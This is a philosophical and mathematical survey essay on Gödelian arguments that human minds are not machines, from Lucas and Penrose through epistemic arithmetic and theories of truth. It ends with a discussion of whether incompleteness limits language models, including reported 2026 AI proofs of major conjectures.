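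The argument fails condition 7 here, because that condition requires a person who succeeds where the machine fails. To succeed, the person must establish that G is true, not just that G is true if F is consistent. Lucas can prove this conditional and believe that F is consistent. But a machine can also prove the conditional, and a programmer can easily make it print that it believes F is consistent. If only proofs count, neither Lucas nor the machine establishes that G is true. Gödel's theorem limits only what the machine can prove, so it no longer rules out the machine's success if reasonable beliefs count too.

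### Knowing which machine one is

Paul Benacerraf raised a different difficulty for step 4 in 1967. A person who is M may not know it. To get from "I am consistent" to Con(F), which is a claim about one particular program, I need to know that the program is mine. Similarly, someone who doesn't know that Smith wrote an anonymous letter may be sure that its writer is honest and still have doubts about Smith.

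Benacerraf concludes that the argument supports only an either-or claim: either no formal system captures everything people can do in arithmetic, or one does but people cannot understand its specification well enough to apply Gödel's method to it. Gödel drew a related either-or conclusion in 1951.

Lucas answers that other mathematicians and computers could help him work out the Gödel sentence G of a very complicated machine. But a short program can write down G from the text of the machine's formal system F, however long that text is. It is harder to recognise that F is consistent, and in a program as complicated as a brain there may be no way to tell by inspection.

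Lucas also insists that the mechanist name a definite machine and stick to it. That is fair if the mechanist claims to have a working model of the mind, but most mechanists claim only that we are *some* machine, which can be true even if nobody ever identifies it.

A defender of Lucas might demand that a mechanist who names a machine M also vouch for its consistency. Lucas could then accept this assurance and conclude that G is true. But if we gave M the same assurance as a new axiom, M could derive G in a few lines. Lucas replies that a machine with a new axiom is a different machine, whereas a conscious being can take account of its own workings without acquiring a new part. This contrast comes from a view about consciousness that Gödel's theorem does not support. Lucas seems to see this, since he remarks that his thesis is becoming "more a matter of conceptual analysis than mathematical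 discovery".

### Whether people are consistent

The objections so far grant step 2, that the arithmetic I produce is a consistent formal system. Putnam also suggested to Lucas that humans might be inconsistent machines, which Gödel's theorem does not cover.

Lucas concedes that everyone is sometimes inconsistent but describes our inconsistencies as "mistakes rather than set policies". He argues that a truly inconsistent machine would assert anything at all, which people don't do. When we notice a contradiction, we withdraw something.

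A mechanist can answer this in several ways. The contradiction might be so deep in our thinking that we never run into it. Or we might reason by a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction does not imply everything. Lucas himself considers a machine that, whenever it proves both a statement and its negation, hides the contradiction by rejecting the one with the longer proof. He objects that this rule is arbitrary, because reasonable people who find that an axiom leads to a contradiction give up the axiom rather than merely refuse to follow the argument to its end. This is a fair description of good mathematicians, but it is too generous to people in general.

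Daniel Dennett objected that people do not go around stating theorems in a uniform vocabulary. They joke, make slips of the tongue and contradict themselves, so it is hard to tell which of their utterances belong to F. Lucas replied that he was assuming, in mechanism's favor, that it could explain all this. He added that some people do produce theorems of arithmetic, so an adequate model of the mind must be able to produce them too.

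A machine that can withdraw its mistakes is a bigger problem for step 2 than Lucas allows. The logician Hartley Rogers suggested a machine that provisionally adopts unproved statements and drops them if they lead to a contradiction. Lucas thinks that Gödel's method still works on any such machine, as long as it follows definite rules. But a program could assert of every program in turn that it runs for ever, while running them all side by side and withdrawing the assertion about any that stops. The assertions it never withdraws are exactly the true ones. No program can list all of these assertions and no others. If one could, we could solve the halting problem by waiting for a given program either to stop or to appear on the list.

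So a machine can follow definite rules throughout and still make lasting assertions that, taken together, are not the theorems of any formal system. Gödel's first theorem does not apply to them, because it requires axioms that a program can list. A theorem of Tarski's still implies that if all the machine's lasting assertions in arithmetic are true, it misses some arithmetical truths. That assumption, soundness, is stronger than consistency. Also, nothing marks an assertion as one that will last. People who correct their mistakes are in much the same position, so it is doubtful that they satisfy the hypotheses of Gödel's theorem, as condition 2 requires.

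### From one machine to every machine

Even if Lucas could defeat one machine, step 5 requires him to defeat any machine anybody names. David Lewis objected in 1969 that Lucas had not shown he could do this. Lewis used "Lucas arithmetic" to mean the arithmetic, including Gödel sentences, that people could produce if Lucas were right. He granted that no machine could produce all of it, but saw no reason to think that Lucas could tell in general which statements belong to it. Lucas answered that he needs only "a small, relevant part", the one theorem that the named machine cannot prove.

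For a single machine this is correct. But the theorem Lucas needs is different for each machine, so he needs a general ability to find the right theorem and recognise that it is true. A system F is consistent exactly when a program that searches F's proofs for a contradiction runs for ever. Lucas would therefore have to be very good at recognising programs that run for ever. One such program searches for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem, and mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove that it never stops. Gödel's theorem gives no reason to think people have a general method for recognising such programs, and Turing's theorem shows that no program can do so in every case.

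The same problem arises when Lucas outdoes a machine that adds Gödel sentences automatically. Let F₀ be the original system, F₁ be F₀ with its Gödel sentence added, and so on. All these systems together form a new system with its own Gödel sentence, which we can add to start another infinite series. Lucas is right that this never ends, but to take the next step, someone must describe all the steps so far, and the descriptions get harder and harder to understand. No program can recognise every description that works, and there is no evidence that a person could.

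C. H. Whiteley disputes the argument's inference from such a failure. In *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962), a reply to Lucas, he accepts Lucas's account of Gödel's procedure and does not claim that mechanism is true, but he calls the argument "a kind of logical conjuring-trick". His counterexample is the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, so the sentence is true, and everyone except Lucas can consistently assert it.

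The two cases aren't quite parallel, because a Gödel sentence is an exact statement about numbers, while "assert" is a vague word for something people do. Whiteley's sentence is still an effective objection to step 5. You can consistently assert a truth about Lucas that he cannot, but this shows only that you are not Lucas, not that you are a different kind of being. Similarly, an outsider's ability to accept the Gödel sentence of M shows at most that the outsider is not M.

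David Boyer objected in 1983 that a person produces only a finite number of statements in a lifetime, so a machine could store and print them all. Lucas replied that the question is what a living person *could* do, not what the person has done by the end of their life. That is reasonable, but it makes his argument about an idealised person with unlimited time. Nobody has observed such a person, so condition 6, about time and memory, is hard to check on the human side.

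### Penrose's versions

The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), using Turing's theorem where Lucas had used Gödel's. He added that mathematicians convince one another by argument, so if each of them follows an algorithm, it would seem to be essentially the same one. None of them can know what it is, because otherwise they could construct its Gödel sentence and see that it was true. Penrose found it absurd that mathematics, which proceeds by steps that people can see to be correct, should depend on an algorithm that nobody can recognise. But this is less strange than it sounds, since English speakers largely agree about which sentences are grammatical even though hardly any of them can state the rules.

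*Shadows of the Mind* (1994) opens with a more careful version. Let C₀(n), C₁(n), C₂(n) and so on be all the computations that can act on a single number n. Suppose that a procedure A combines all the methods mathematicians have for showing that a computation never stops. The procedure takes two numbers, q and n, and stops only if it concludes that C_q(n) never stops. Suppose also that A is sound, so that this conclusion is always correct.

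1. Give A the same number twice. A(n, n) is now a computation on the single number n, so it is somewhere in the list. Call it C_k(n).
2. Let n be k. Then A(k, k) and C_k(k) are the same computation.
3. If this computation stopped, A would have established that C_k(k) never stops. That would be a mistake, and A makes none. So the computation never stops.
4. We have therefore shown that C_k(k) never stops, although A cannot show it.

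If we know that A is sound, we know something that A cannot establish, so A does not contain all our methods. Penrose concludes that mathematicians do not use a *knowably sound* algorithm to find out what is true.

This is a valid argument for a weaker conclusion than the one Lucas drew, because the word "knowably" allows for the objections of Putnam and Benacerraf. Mathematicians might still use an algorithm that is sound but that they cannot know to be sound, or one that is slightly unsound. Penrose considered these possibilities implausible, partly because he thought natural selection would not have given our ancestors an unknowable algorithm for advanced mathematics when they had no use for one. But evolution might have favoured a general ability to reason and learn, which people later applied to mathematics. A program that simulated such a brain neuron by neuron would not contain a list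 of mathematical axioms for anyone to judge.

Penrose accepts that mathematicians make mistakes, which they can correct by their own standards. He claims soundness only for the statements that they hold to be "unassailably" true. Drew McDermott, a computer scientist, found that word too vague. He cited Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem, which competent mathematicians accepted until Percy Heawood showed in 1890 that it was faulty. Penrose can reply that the proof was never unassailable, but this would mean that mathematicians cannot always tell at the time which of their results are unassailable.

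The logician Solomon Feferman found technical mistakes in the treatment of Gödel's theorem in Penrose's book, including some about which kind of consistency the theorem requires. The distinction matters because soundness is a lot to assume about anyone's reasoning, and G is true even if F is merely consistent. Correcting such mistakes doesn't refute Penrose's argument and can even let him assume less. But he still has to explain how we know the algorithm is consistent, which was Putnam's question to Lucas.

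Penrose then proposed that consciousness arises from quantum processes in microtubules, which are protein tubes inside cells. A computer can simulate ordinary quantum mechanics, if slowly, so his proposal also needs new physics that no computer can simulate. The philosopher David Chalmers wrote in a commentary on the book that readers who reject the Gödelian arguments have little reason to accept this proposal. He also doubted that it would explain consciousness, because it is no clearer why quantum processes in microtubules should produce an inner life than why computation should. Chalmers paid most attention to what Penrose called his new argument, a later version of the Gödelian argument that was meant to work even if we don't know in advance that the algorithm is sound.

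### What the AI mathematics of 2026 bears on

In 1961 Lucas expected machines to outdo people in nearly all respects, with the Gödel sentence as their one weakness, and he never claimed that they would be bad at mathematics. He allowed that people might some day build a mind out of "very, very complicated systems", though he would no longer call it a machine. Many people who appeal to Gödel have a broader claim in mind, that mathematics requires an insight no computation can supply. Penrose presented his argument as one against computational models of mathematical understanding in general. The results AI models produced in 2026 are strong evidence against the broader claim.

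On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems that it had given to a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63 per cent of the 372 were complete solutions and another 27 per cent settled special cases. For 42 per cent, the model's results included a full proof in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. One result was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years. She found the paper presenting the proof horribly written and some of its citations irrelevant, but said that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code".

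On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that the company's models had proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers. The Lean proof is 17.4 million lines long, according to Aaronson (2026), *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, which Leslie Valiant conjectured in the 1970s. This means that no method using only addition and multiplication can compute the permanent, a quantity defined for any square table of numbers, in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the table's size (Aaronson 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*). AI models can therefore prove impossibility theorems as well as be subject to them.

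Given unlimited time, a program that checks every possible proof in order of length will find these theorems, as it will any theorem that has a proof. But the number of possible proofs multiplies with every extra symbol, so blind search would take impossibly long to reach an interesting one. Mathematicians manage because they have a sense of which ideas are worth trying, which is much of what people mean by insight. Leech and colleagues estimate that the October results each took about three hours of ordinary computing, at a very rough cost of $100 to $1,000. Finding proofs like these at that cost requires something that serves the same purpose as insight.

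In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer calls two of OpenAI's solutions "deeply creative". Both use a trick of Sauer's own, which replaces one kind of geometrical object with another from a different field, and they apply it to problems that he considered as far apart as they could be. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) describes the leading systems as superhuman at solving open problems.

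De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof in the full sense has to be something people can share and understand, and that the AI proofs have not given anyone insight. Moshkovitz's struggle with the Unique Games paper illustrates their point. This is a serious complaint about what mathematicians gain from these proofs, but a machine can now *find* the idea that makes a proof work, even if readers gain no insight from it. A critic could still hold that real insight requires conscious understanding, which a list of proved theorems cannot demonstrate. Penrose believed something like this, but his Gödelian argument was supposed to show it from what mathematicians can do.

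The models are also a fairly close match for the possibility that Penrose thought implausible. They run on ordinary computers, so they are algorithms. Nobody can tell from the billions of numbers inside them whether their reasoning is sound, and it isn't always. Within days of the October release, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs, and fourteen others had needed repairs. An algorithm that nobody knows to be sound can therefore be extremely good at mathematics, at least when someone checks its work. This removes one of the main reasons for thinking that human mathematicians could not be algorithms, though it does not prove that they are.

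None of this contradicts Gödel's theorem or gets round it. Lean's rules and axioms make up a formal system, and the 17.4 million lines about the Riemann hypothesis prove a theorem within that system. If the system is consistent, it has a Gödel sentence that neither an AI model nor a human can prove in Lean. Mathematicians who trust Lean still believe the sentence, mainly because Lean's axioms seem reasonable and nobody has found a contradiction in them. A program can use the same evidence.

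## Formal theories of what an ideal mathematician can know

Gödel drew a weaker conclusion from his theorems than Lucas and Penrose did. In his 1951 Gibbs lecture to the American Mathematical Society, he argued that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine", even within pure mathematics, or some problems about whole-number solutions of polynomial equations are absolutely unsolvable. A problem is absolutely unsolvable if no proof a human could conceive would settle it. He called this claim, now known as Gödel's disjunction, a "mathematically established fact" and allowed that both halves might be true.

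### Why the theorem yields only "or"

In *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, Koellner (2018) sets out Gödel's reasoning with three collections of arithmetical sentences. T contains the true sentences, K contains those an ideal human mathematician could prove, and F contains those that some formal system proves.

1. Assume that K contains only truths.
2. Suppose that some system F proves exactly the sentences in K. Then F is sound.
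3. By the first incompleteness theorem, F fails to prove some true sentence, so that sentence is not in K.
4. The negation of that sentence is false, so it is not in K either. The ideal mathematician can therefore never settle the question.

So if the mind is a machine, some problems are absolutely unsolvable. This is another form of the disjunction. Aldini, Fano and Graziani explain in *Do the Self-knowing Machines Dream of Knowing their Factivity?* that the disjunction excludes only the case in which the mind is a machine and every problem is solvable for it. The mind may be a machine with unsolvable problems, or it may be more than a machine, with or without such problems.

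The argument is about an idealised mind that never errs and has unlimited time and memory. It also requires a definite fact about which sentences this mind could prove.

Removing the "or" would require showing that no system F matches K. Gödel saw that his theorem shows this only for systems the mathematician can prove sound. Anyone who can prove that F is sound can also prove Con(F), which F cannot. But some system might match K exactly without anyone being able to prove it sound. In that case, Gödel said, the mind would be a machine that cannot fully understand its own workings, and it might mistake this inability for boundlessness. In 1972 he added that people might even discover such a machine empirically and come to trust it because its theorems kept turning out right, though they would never have a proof that all of them were.

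Gödel thought that either half of the disjunction would count against materialism. If the mind surpasses every machine, he argued, it cannot be just a brain, which seems to be a machine with finitely many parts. If some problems are absolutely unsolvable, he argued, mathematics cannot be our own creation, because a creator knows everything about what he creates. The second inference is doubtful, since someone who makes up the rules of a game may not know everything that follows from them.

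Gödel believed that the mind surpasses every machine and that no problem is absolutely unsolvable, but he did not claim to have proved either. He expected a proof that the mind is not a machine once someone had resolved the paradoxes about concepts, such as truth, that can apply to themselves.

### Epistemic arithmetic

Perhaps a cleverer argument could establish the first half without waiting for that. To find out, we need to write down exactly what we are assuming about K. William Reinhardt, Stewart Shapiro and others did so in the 1980s with epistemic arithmetic, which adds to Peano arithmetic a symbol K, read as "it is knowable that". For all sentences φ and ψ, it has these axioms:

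| Axiom | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Kφ, if φ is a truth of logic | Every truth of logic is knowable. |
| K(φ → ψ) → (Kφ → Kψ) | If an implication and its first part are knowable, so is its second part. |
| Kφ → φ | Only truths are knowable. |
| Kφ → KKφ | If something is knowable, it is knowable that it is knowable. |

Further axioms state that each of these principles and each axiom of Peano arithmetic is knowable. The ideal mathematician therefore knows, for every sentence φ, that φ is true if it is knowable, and in this sense knows that they are sound.

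These are very generous assumptions. Most truths of logic have more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe, and the first axiom makes all of them knowable. Koellner is deliberately generous, because if these assumptions can't prove that the mathematician surpasses every machine, weaker ones can't either. He also adds Alfred Tarski's standard axioms for truth, which gives a theory called EAT. Reinhardt showed that EAT proves Gödel's disjunction, so Gödel was right that it follows from fairly natural assumptions.

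### Being a machine without knowing which

Suppose that we number all possible machines and let Fₑ be the set of arithmetical sentences that machine e outputs. "I am machine e" will mean only that these are exactly the arithmetical sentences I can know, regardless of how the machine and I arrive at them. Reinhardt distinguished three claims:

| Claim | In symbols | Consistent with EAT? |
|---|---|---|
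| I am some machine. | ∃e (K = Fₑ) | Yes (Reinhardt) |
| I know that I am some machine. | K ∃e (K = Fₑ) | Yes (Carlson) |
| There is a machine that I know I am. | ∃e K (K = Fₑ) | No (Reinhardt) |

The last two differ only in the order of K and ∃. Detectives can likewise know that somebody robbed a bank without knowing that any particular person robbed it.

The third claim fails for much the same reason that no program solves the halting problem. Suppose I know that a particular machine M outputs exactly the arithmetical sentences I can know.

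1. I write a program r that takes the text of any program and searches M's outputs for the sentence "this program never halts when run on its own text". If r finds the sentence, it halts. Let p be the sentence "r never halts when run on its own text".
2. Run on its own text, r halts exactly if M outputs p. Since I know that M outputs just what I can know, I know that p is false if and only if I can know p.
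3. I also know that if I can know p, then p is true.
4. If I could know p, then p would be both false and true. So I cannot know p, and by step 2 it follows that p is true.
5. I have now derived p from things I know, so I can know p. That contradicts step 4.

The first claim is consistent with EAT. If "knowable" is read as "provable in EAT", all the axioms are true, and a program can list everything knowable by listing all the proofs. The mathematician knows that 0 = 1 is not knowable, but this does not violate the second incompleteness theorem. The mathematician doesn't know that "knowable" and "provable in EAT" amount to the same thing, and so cannot turn this knowledge into a proof that EAT is consistent. Benacerraf had described this possibility informally in his reply to Lucas.

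The second claim is much harder to deal with, because the mathematician now knows that some machine matches everything he can know, and that machine must also output whatever follows from this extra knowledge. Reinhardt conjectured that the claim was consistent, and Timothy Carlson proved it in 2000. Carlson's proof divides knowledge into stages, each of which can refer only to knowledge from earlier stages, and then merges the stages into one. The proof uses deep results about infinite ordinal numbers. Alexander (2013) proved a weaker version by more elementary methods in *Fast-collapsing theories*.

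It follows that no argument from the axioms of EAT can show that the mind is not a machine. Koellner thinks these axioms cover every assumption that Lucas and the early Penrose made explicit. A defender of Lucas could add the assumption that an ideal mathematician can tell whether any given formal system is consistent. However, no machine can do that, so the argument would then assume its conclusion.

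Reinhardt's proof that I cannot know which machine I am depends on step 3, where I use my knowledge that I am sound. In *A machine that knows its own code*, Alexander (2013) constructs a machine that knows its own code but does not know that it is sound. Everything the machine knows is true, so the sentence p is true and the machine cannot know it. To build the machine, Alexander writes axioms stating that a program n lists everything the machine knows, then uses a theorem of Stephen Kleene's to choose n so that the program does list the consequences of those axioms.

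Such a machine can know its code or its soundness, but not both. It may still know that it is sound about particular sentences, and Aldini and colleagues give an example. Alexander also describes groups of ranked machines in which each machine knows the codes of all the others, but the soundness only of those ranked below it.

### Penrose's new argument

Penrose's earlier argument showed at most that mathematicians do not use a *knowably* sound algorithm. In *Shadows of the Mind* he also gave a new argument, which was meant to work without that qualification. It assumes that I know I am sound, but not that I know which machine I am. Stern, in *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox*, reconstructs it line by line. In outline, it runs:

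1. Suppose that I am F. Whatever I can know is true, so F is sound.
2. Let F′ be F with the extra axiom "I am F". We are supposing that this axiom is true, so F′ is sound as well.
3. The Gödel sentence of F′, call it G′, is therefore true, and F′ does not prove it.
4. I have now shown that if I am F, then G′ is true. This conditional is something I can know, whether or not I am F.
5. If I am F, then F proves everything I can know, including this conditional.
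6. But then F′, which has "I am F" as an axiom, proves G′. That contradicts step 3, so I am not F. Since F could be any system, I am not a machine.

This argument is ingenious because it avoids the objections Putnam and Benacerraf made to Lucas. I reason only about what would follow *if* I were F, so I never have to establish that F is consistent or recognise F as my own.

Step 5 requires F to prove a sentence about my own knowledge, so "I am F" now has to mean that F matches me on every sentence, not just on arithmetical ones. To state this, we need a predicate "knowable" that applies to the code numbers of sentences, including sentences that contain "knowable". The K of epistemic arithmetic isn't enough, because it is an operator that we write in front of one sentence at a time.

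A predicate that applies to itself in this way leads to a paradox. By Gödel's method we can construct a sentence D that means "D is not knowable". If D were knowable, it would be true, and therefore not knowable. So D is not knowable. This proves D, and whatever we can prove is knowable, so D is also knowable, which is a contradiction. Richard Montague published a general theorem of this kind in 1963. The proof uses only two assumptions, that whatever is knowable is true and that whatever we can prove is knowable, and Penrose needs both. They contradict each other whether or not anyone is a machine, so the contradiction in step 6 is no evidence that "I am F" is false.

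Shapiro made this objection in *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose's new argument* (2003). He found that the usual ways of restricting such predicates either invalidate Penrose's reasoning or need assumptions that a mechanist can reject. For example, applying "knowable" only to arithmetical sentences removes the paradox, but the argument then stops at step 4, because the conditional there mentions what I can know and so is not a sentence of arithmetic. The logician Per Lindström had already judged the new argument inconclusive in 2001.

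### Repairing the argument with a theory of truth

Another approach treats paradoxes about knowledge as paradoxes about truth. The best-known paradox about truth is the liar, a sentence that amounts to "this sentence is not true". If a consistent theory of truth can handle the liar, and "whatever is knowable is true" is made an axiom using that theory's notion of truth, the paradox about knowability disappears too. This approach can also be used to test Gödel's expectation that solving the paradoxes would yield a proof that the mind is not a machine.

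Koellner builds a system of this kind, DTK, from a theory of truth that Solomon Feferman published in 2008. In this theory, some sentences are determinate, including every sentence of arithmetic but not the liar sentence. In general, we may infer that φ is true from φ only if φ is determinate. Similarly, we may infer that φ is knowable from a proof of φ only if we can also prove that φ is determinate.

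*On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II* (Koellner, 2018) shows that DTK proves Gödel's disjunction but, assuming DTK proves no false sentences of arithmetic, can neither prove nor refute either half. A system can prove an "or" without proving either half. For example, every system in classical logic proves "G or not G" for its own Gödel sentence G. Koellner also shows that the two halves of the disjunction remain undecided under stronger axioms about knowability, and he gives reasons to doubt that any other plausible theory of truth would settle them.

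Penrose's argument is invalid in DTK because "I am F" is about all sentences, including indeterminate ones, and so is itself indeterminate. We therefore cannot treat it as true in step 2, or treat the conditional as knowable in step 4. Corradini and Galvan (2022), in *Analysis of Penrose's Second Argument Formalised in DTK System*, reply that both steps are legitimate if "I am F" means only that F and I agree about arithmetic. But then step 5 fails, because F could agree with me about arithmetic without proving a conditional about my knowledge. They conclude that if such an F exists, humans can know at least one truth outside arithmetic that F cannot derive. Even if they are right, this is much weaker than Penrose's claim that people surpass machines in mathematics itself.

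A later paper, *A Note on Gödel's First Disjunct Formalised in DTK System* (Corradini and Galvan, 2024), argues that every formal system differs from the human mind somewhere, though the system may derive more arithmetic than the mind. It adds that no human can know that such a system is consistent. This claim is mistaken. Peano arithmetic plus the negation of its Gödel sentence is consistent, and an ideal mathematician could know this, but the system derives that negation, which nobody can know because it is false. The claim would be correct with "sound" in place of "consistent".

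Stern (2018), in *Proving that the Mind Is Not a Machine?*, found that one theory of truth, called KF after Saul Kripke and Feferman, does yield such a proof. Suppose that the knowable sentences are exactly the theorems of some system that uses classical logic. Every such system proves "L or not L", where L is the liar sentence, so "L or not L" would be knowable and therefore true. But in KF an "or" sentence is true only if one of its halves is true, and neither L nor "not L" can be. The knowable sentences therefore can't be exactly the theorems of any such system.

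Stern's proof gives little support to the view that humans have a special insight into mathematics. In it, the machine derives a sentence that the *human* cannot know. The proof also applies only to machines whose outputs include all of classical logic. Although KF proves that the mind is not a machine, it cannot prove that this conclusion is true, because in KF a theorem need not be true. Stern calls this feature of such theories pathological and doubts that an argument based on it can convince anyone.

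### How ideal is the ideal mathematician?

All of these arguments assume that the question of what an ideal mathematician could know has a definite answer, and several people who work on them doubt this. Stern is "very skeptical" that anyone can say anything interesting and coherent about provability in this absolute sense. Koellner compares entering the debate to entering Kafka's castle, where everything proceeds rationally once we accept an implausible scenario. He thinks the idealisation already goes wrong with the axiom that all truths of logic are knowable.

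What an ideal mathematician can know depends on how far she is idealised. If K contains only what real people will ever prove, then a program can match it, as David Boyer pointed out against Lucas, and many problems will remain unsolved. At the other extreme, a mathematician who can check infinitely many cases could settle Goldbach's conjecture by checking every even number. By nesting such searches, she could answer every question in arithmetic, which no machine can do. Gödel's disjunction is interesting only for a mathematician between these extremes, who has unlimited time but still uses human methods.

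It is hard to say what those methods include. Gödel described an endless series of increasingly strong systems. Second-order arithmetic, which also deals with sets of numbers, proves the consistency of Peano arithmetic, and the next level proves the consistency of second-order arithmetic, and so on. An ideal mathematician would presumably accept some of these stronger systems, but nothing in the practice of real mathematicians determines where she would stop.

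Turing machines are also idealised, since no real computer has an unlimited tape, but Turing specified exactly what they do at every step. Nobody has done that for the ideal mathematician. It is therefore doubtful that Gödel's disjunction, as a claim about human beings, meets condition 1, that a claim must have definite content, even though EAT proves a formal version of it. The problem doesn't arise for a computer program, because its code determines its output. If a program's outputs satisfy the axioms of epistemic arithmetic, Reinhardt's theorem applies to it literally, and the program cannot know, in the theory's sense, which program it is.

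## Gödel's theorem applied to language models and trusted AI systems

A language model is a computer program, so its abilities are much more definite than those of an ideal mathematician. The model takes a text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Software then picks a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. This doesn't look much like deriving theorems from axioms. Gödel's first theorem covers only consistent formal systems, so whether it limits a language model depends on which outputs we treat as theorems.

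| What we count | Does Gödel's first theorem apply? |
|---|---|
| Every sentence the model could output | No, because the sentences contradict one another. |
| Sentences of arithmetic that the model usually calls true, and everything that follows from them | Only if no contradiction follows. |
| Sentences for which the model finds a proof that Lean accepts | Yes, if Lean's axioms are consistent. |
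| The same, with new axioms that the model adds by a fixed rule | Yes, if all the axioms together are consistent. |
| The same, with new axioms that the model can also withdraw | Not in general, because there may be no way to list the lasting results. |

The usual formula for a language model's token probabilities never gives exactly zero. Ignoring rounding, every text within the model's length limit therefore has some chance of appearing, including "2 + 2 = 5". The possible outputs include every short sentence and its negation, so they are inconsistent. Always picking the most probable token removes the randomness, but the outputs can still contradict each other because a user can ask the model to argue for opposite conclusions.

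We could instead ask the model whether each sentence of arithmetic is true and count those it calls true more than half the time. The model can read only questions up to a certain length, so it accepts finitely many sentences, whereas a system that contains Robinson arithmetic proves infinitely many. To get a formal system, we can take the accepted sentences as axioms and add all their consequences, but this system is consistent only if the model is extremely reliable. Robinson arithmetic refutes every false multiplication, so if the model accepts the seven axioms of Robinson arithmetic and a single wrong product, the system proves every sentence. A model may also withdraw a mistake when someone points it out, and the statements it never withdraws need not be the theorems of any formal system, as with the self-correcting machines in the debate about Lucas.

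Gödel's theorem does apply if we count only sentences for which the model finds a proof that Lean accepts. But the limit comes from Lean, so it also applies to people who use Lean, and it has little to do with how good the model is. Even an untrained model would eventually produce every Lean proof short enough for it to write, because every text has some chance of appearing. Training matters enormously in practice because it makes good proofs more likely to appear, but Gödel's theorem is only about which proofs exist.

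A model can use more than one set of axioms. *Gödel, Löb, and the formal limits of self-referential AI*, an online research note, points out that automated provers can work in several theories and detect when one is too weak for a given statement. A model could propose "Lean is consistent" as a new axiom and then easily prove Lean's original Gödel sentence. If the model adds axioms by a fixed rule and never withdraws any, a program can list all its results, so they form a single formal system with a new Gödel sentence. If people's advice or experimental results influence the choice of axioms, the model's program alone no longer determines the system. Adding axioms risks adding a false one, because Lean can check that a proof follows from an axiom but not that the axiom is true.

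### Two attempts to apply the theorem directly

Buono (2026) claims in *A Non-Formulable Theorem* that every consistent and sufficiently expressive "finite syntactic system" has at least one theorem about its own limits that it cannot derive. Such a system consists of finitely many symbols, starting expressions and rules for rewriting one expression as another. Buono treats a language model as one of these systems by representing it as a huge lookup table, with one rule for every text up to the length limit. Each rule appends the most probable next token to its text.

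Buono then rightly tries to check whether the model meets the theorem's conditions. On consistency, Buono grants that different prompts can produce contradictory answers, but argues that a single run is consistent because it has only one possible output. That doesn't follow, because a program with only one possible output can still print a statement and then its negation.

Buono suspects that a model may not be expressive enough because its rules are hidden in its weights, where it cannot reason about them as symbols. A simpler and more decisive reason is that the lookup table contains only texts up to a fixed length. It can therefore produce only finitely many texts, and no such system contains Robinson arithmetic, so the theorem does not apply to the model as the paper defines it.

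Buono's fallback is to combine the model with a proof checker such as Lean. Gödel's theorem applies to the combined system, but only because of Lean. Buono also warns that an attacker could use the gaps left by incompleteness to make the combined system loop or give incorrect results. Incompleteness is no reason to expect this, because the checker never accepts a statement without a proof.

The general argument has problems too. Buono defines derivability as decidable because a program can list all derivations, but a sentence that is not yet on the list may still appear later. This mistake is easy to repair, since Gödel's proof needs only a way to check proofs. The claim that a system's rules cannot produce statements about the rules themselves is a more serious problem, because Gödel's code numbers turn such statements into ordinary arithmetic. Peano arithmetic can prove theorems about its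 own limits, for example that if it is consistent, it does not prove its own Gödel sentence.

Buono also suggests that if consciousness includes recognising one's own structural limits, no finite system is fully conscious. Elsewhere in the paper, Buono accepts that humans are finite and have the same limit, so by this argument people would not be fully conscious either.

Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, combines Gödel's theorem with chaos theory. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If an initial error ε grows in proportion to e^(λt) and we can tolerate an error of at most δ, then, up to a constant, predictions are useful for a time of about

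(1/λ) ln(δ/ε).

For example, if errors grow tenfold each day, measuring the starting conditions ten times more precisely gives only one more day of useful forecasts.

Ganguly argues that no AI agent can work out, for every chaotic environment, how far ahead it can predict. He assumes that the agent's reasoning is a consistent formal system with enough arithmetic, but gives no reason to think that any actual agent's reasoning meets this condition. The proof is only a sketch that relates the question to the halting problem without giving a reduction. A reduction would have to turn each program into an environment where the agent's prediction horizon shows whether the program halts.

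Such a reduction may exist, but agents could still estimate their horizon in many particular environments, as weather forecasters do by comparing old forecasts with what happened. The paper also appeals to Gödel's second theorem, but a system that cannot prove its own consistency may still be able to prove a bound on the error of a particular forecast.

Ganguly suggests that language models' mistakes in long chains of reasoning may be an effect similar to chaos, but calls this interpretation illustrative rather than empirical. The comparison is not very close, because written symbols are exact, unlike measurements of the atmosphere, and a program can check each step before the model continues.

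### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

A much more careful result avoids the question of whether an AI system is a formal system. Panigrahy and Sharan (2026), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, consider any program that takes a problem and either gives an answer or outputs "don't know". The program may make random choices. They define three properties:

- A system is **accurate** if it never makes a false claim. It may always answer "don't know", but any other answer that it has some chance of giving must be correct.
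- A group of people **trusts** a system if each of them assumes that it is accurate. The assumption may rest on proofs, tests or both, and it may be mistaken.
- A system has **human-level reasoning** if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

Panigrahy and Sharan prove that no system has all three properties. The third is very demanding, because a system lacks it if it fails on even one problem that some human can provably solve. They defend the definition with an analogy to chess. If a supposedly human-level system struggled with positions that most players could easily solve, we would doubt that it was human-level. This is reasonable for chess positions, but the problems in their proof are different because each contains the system that has to solve it.

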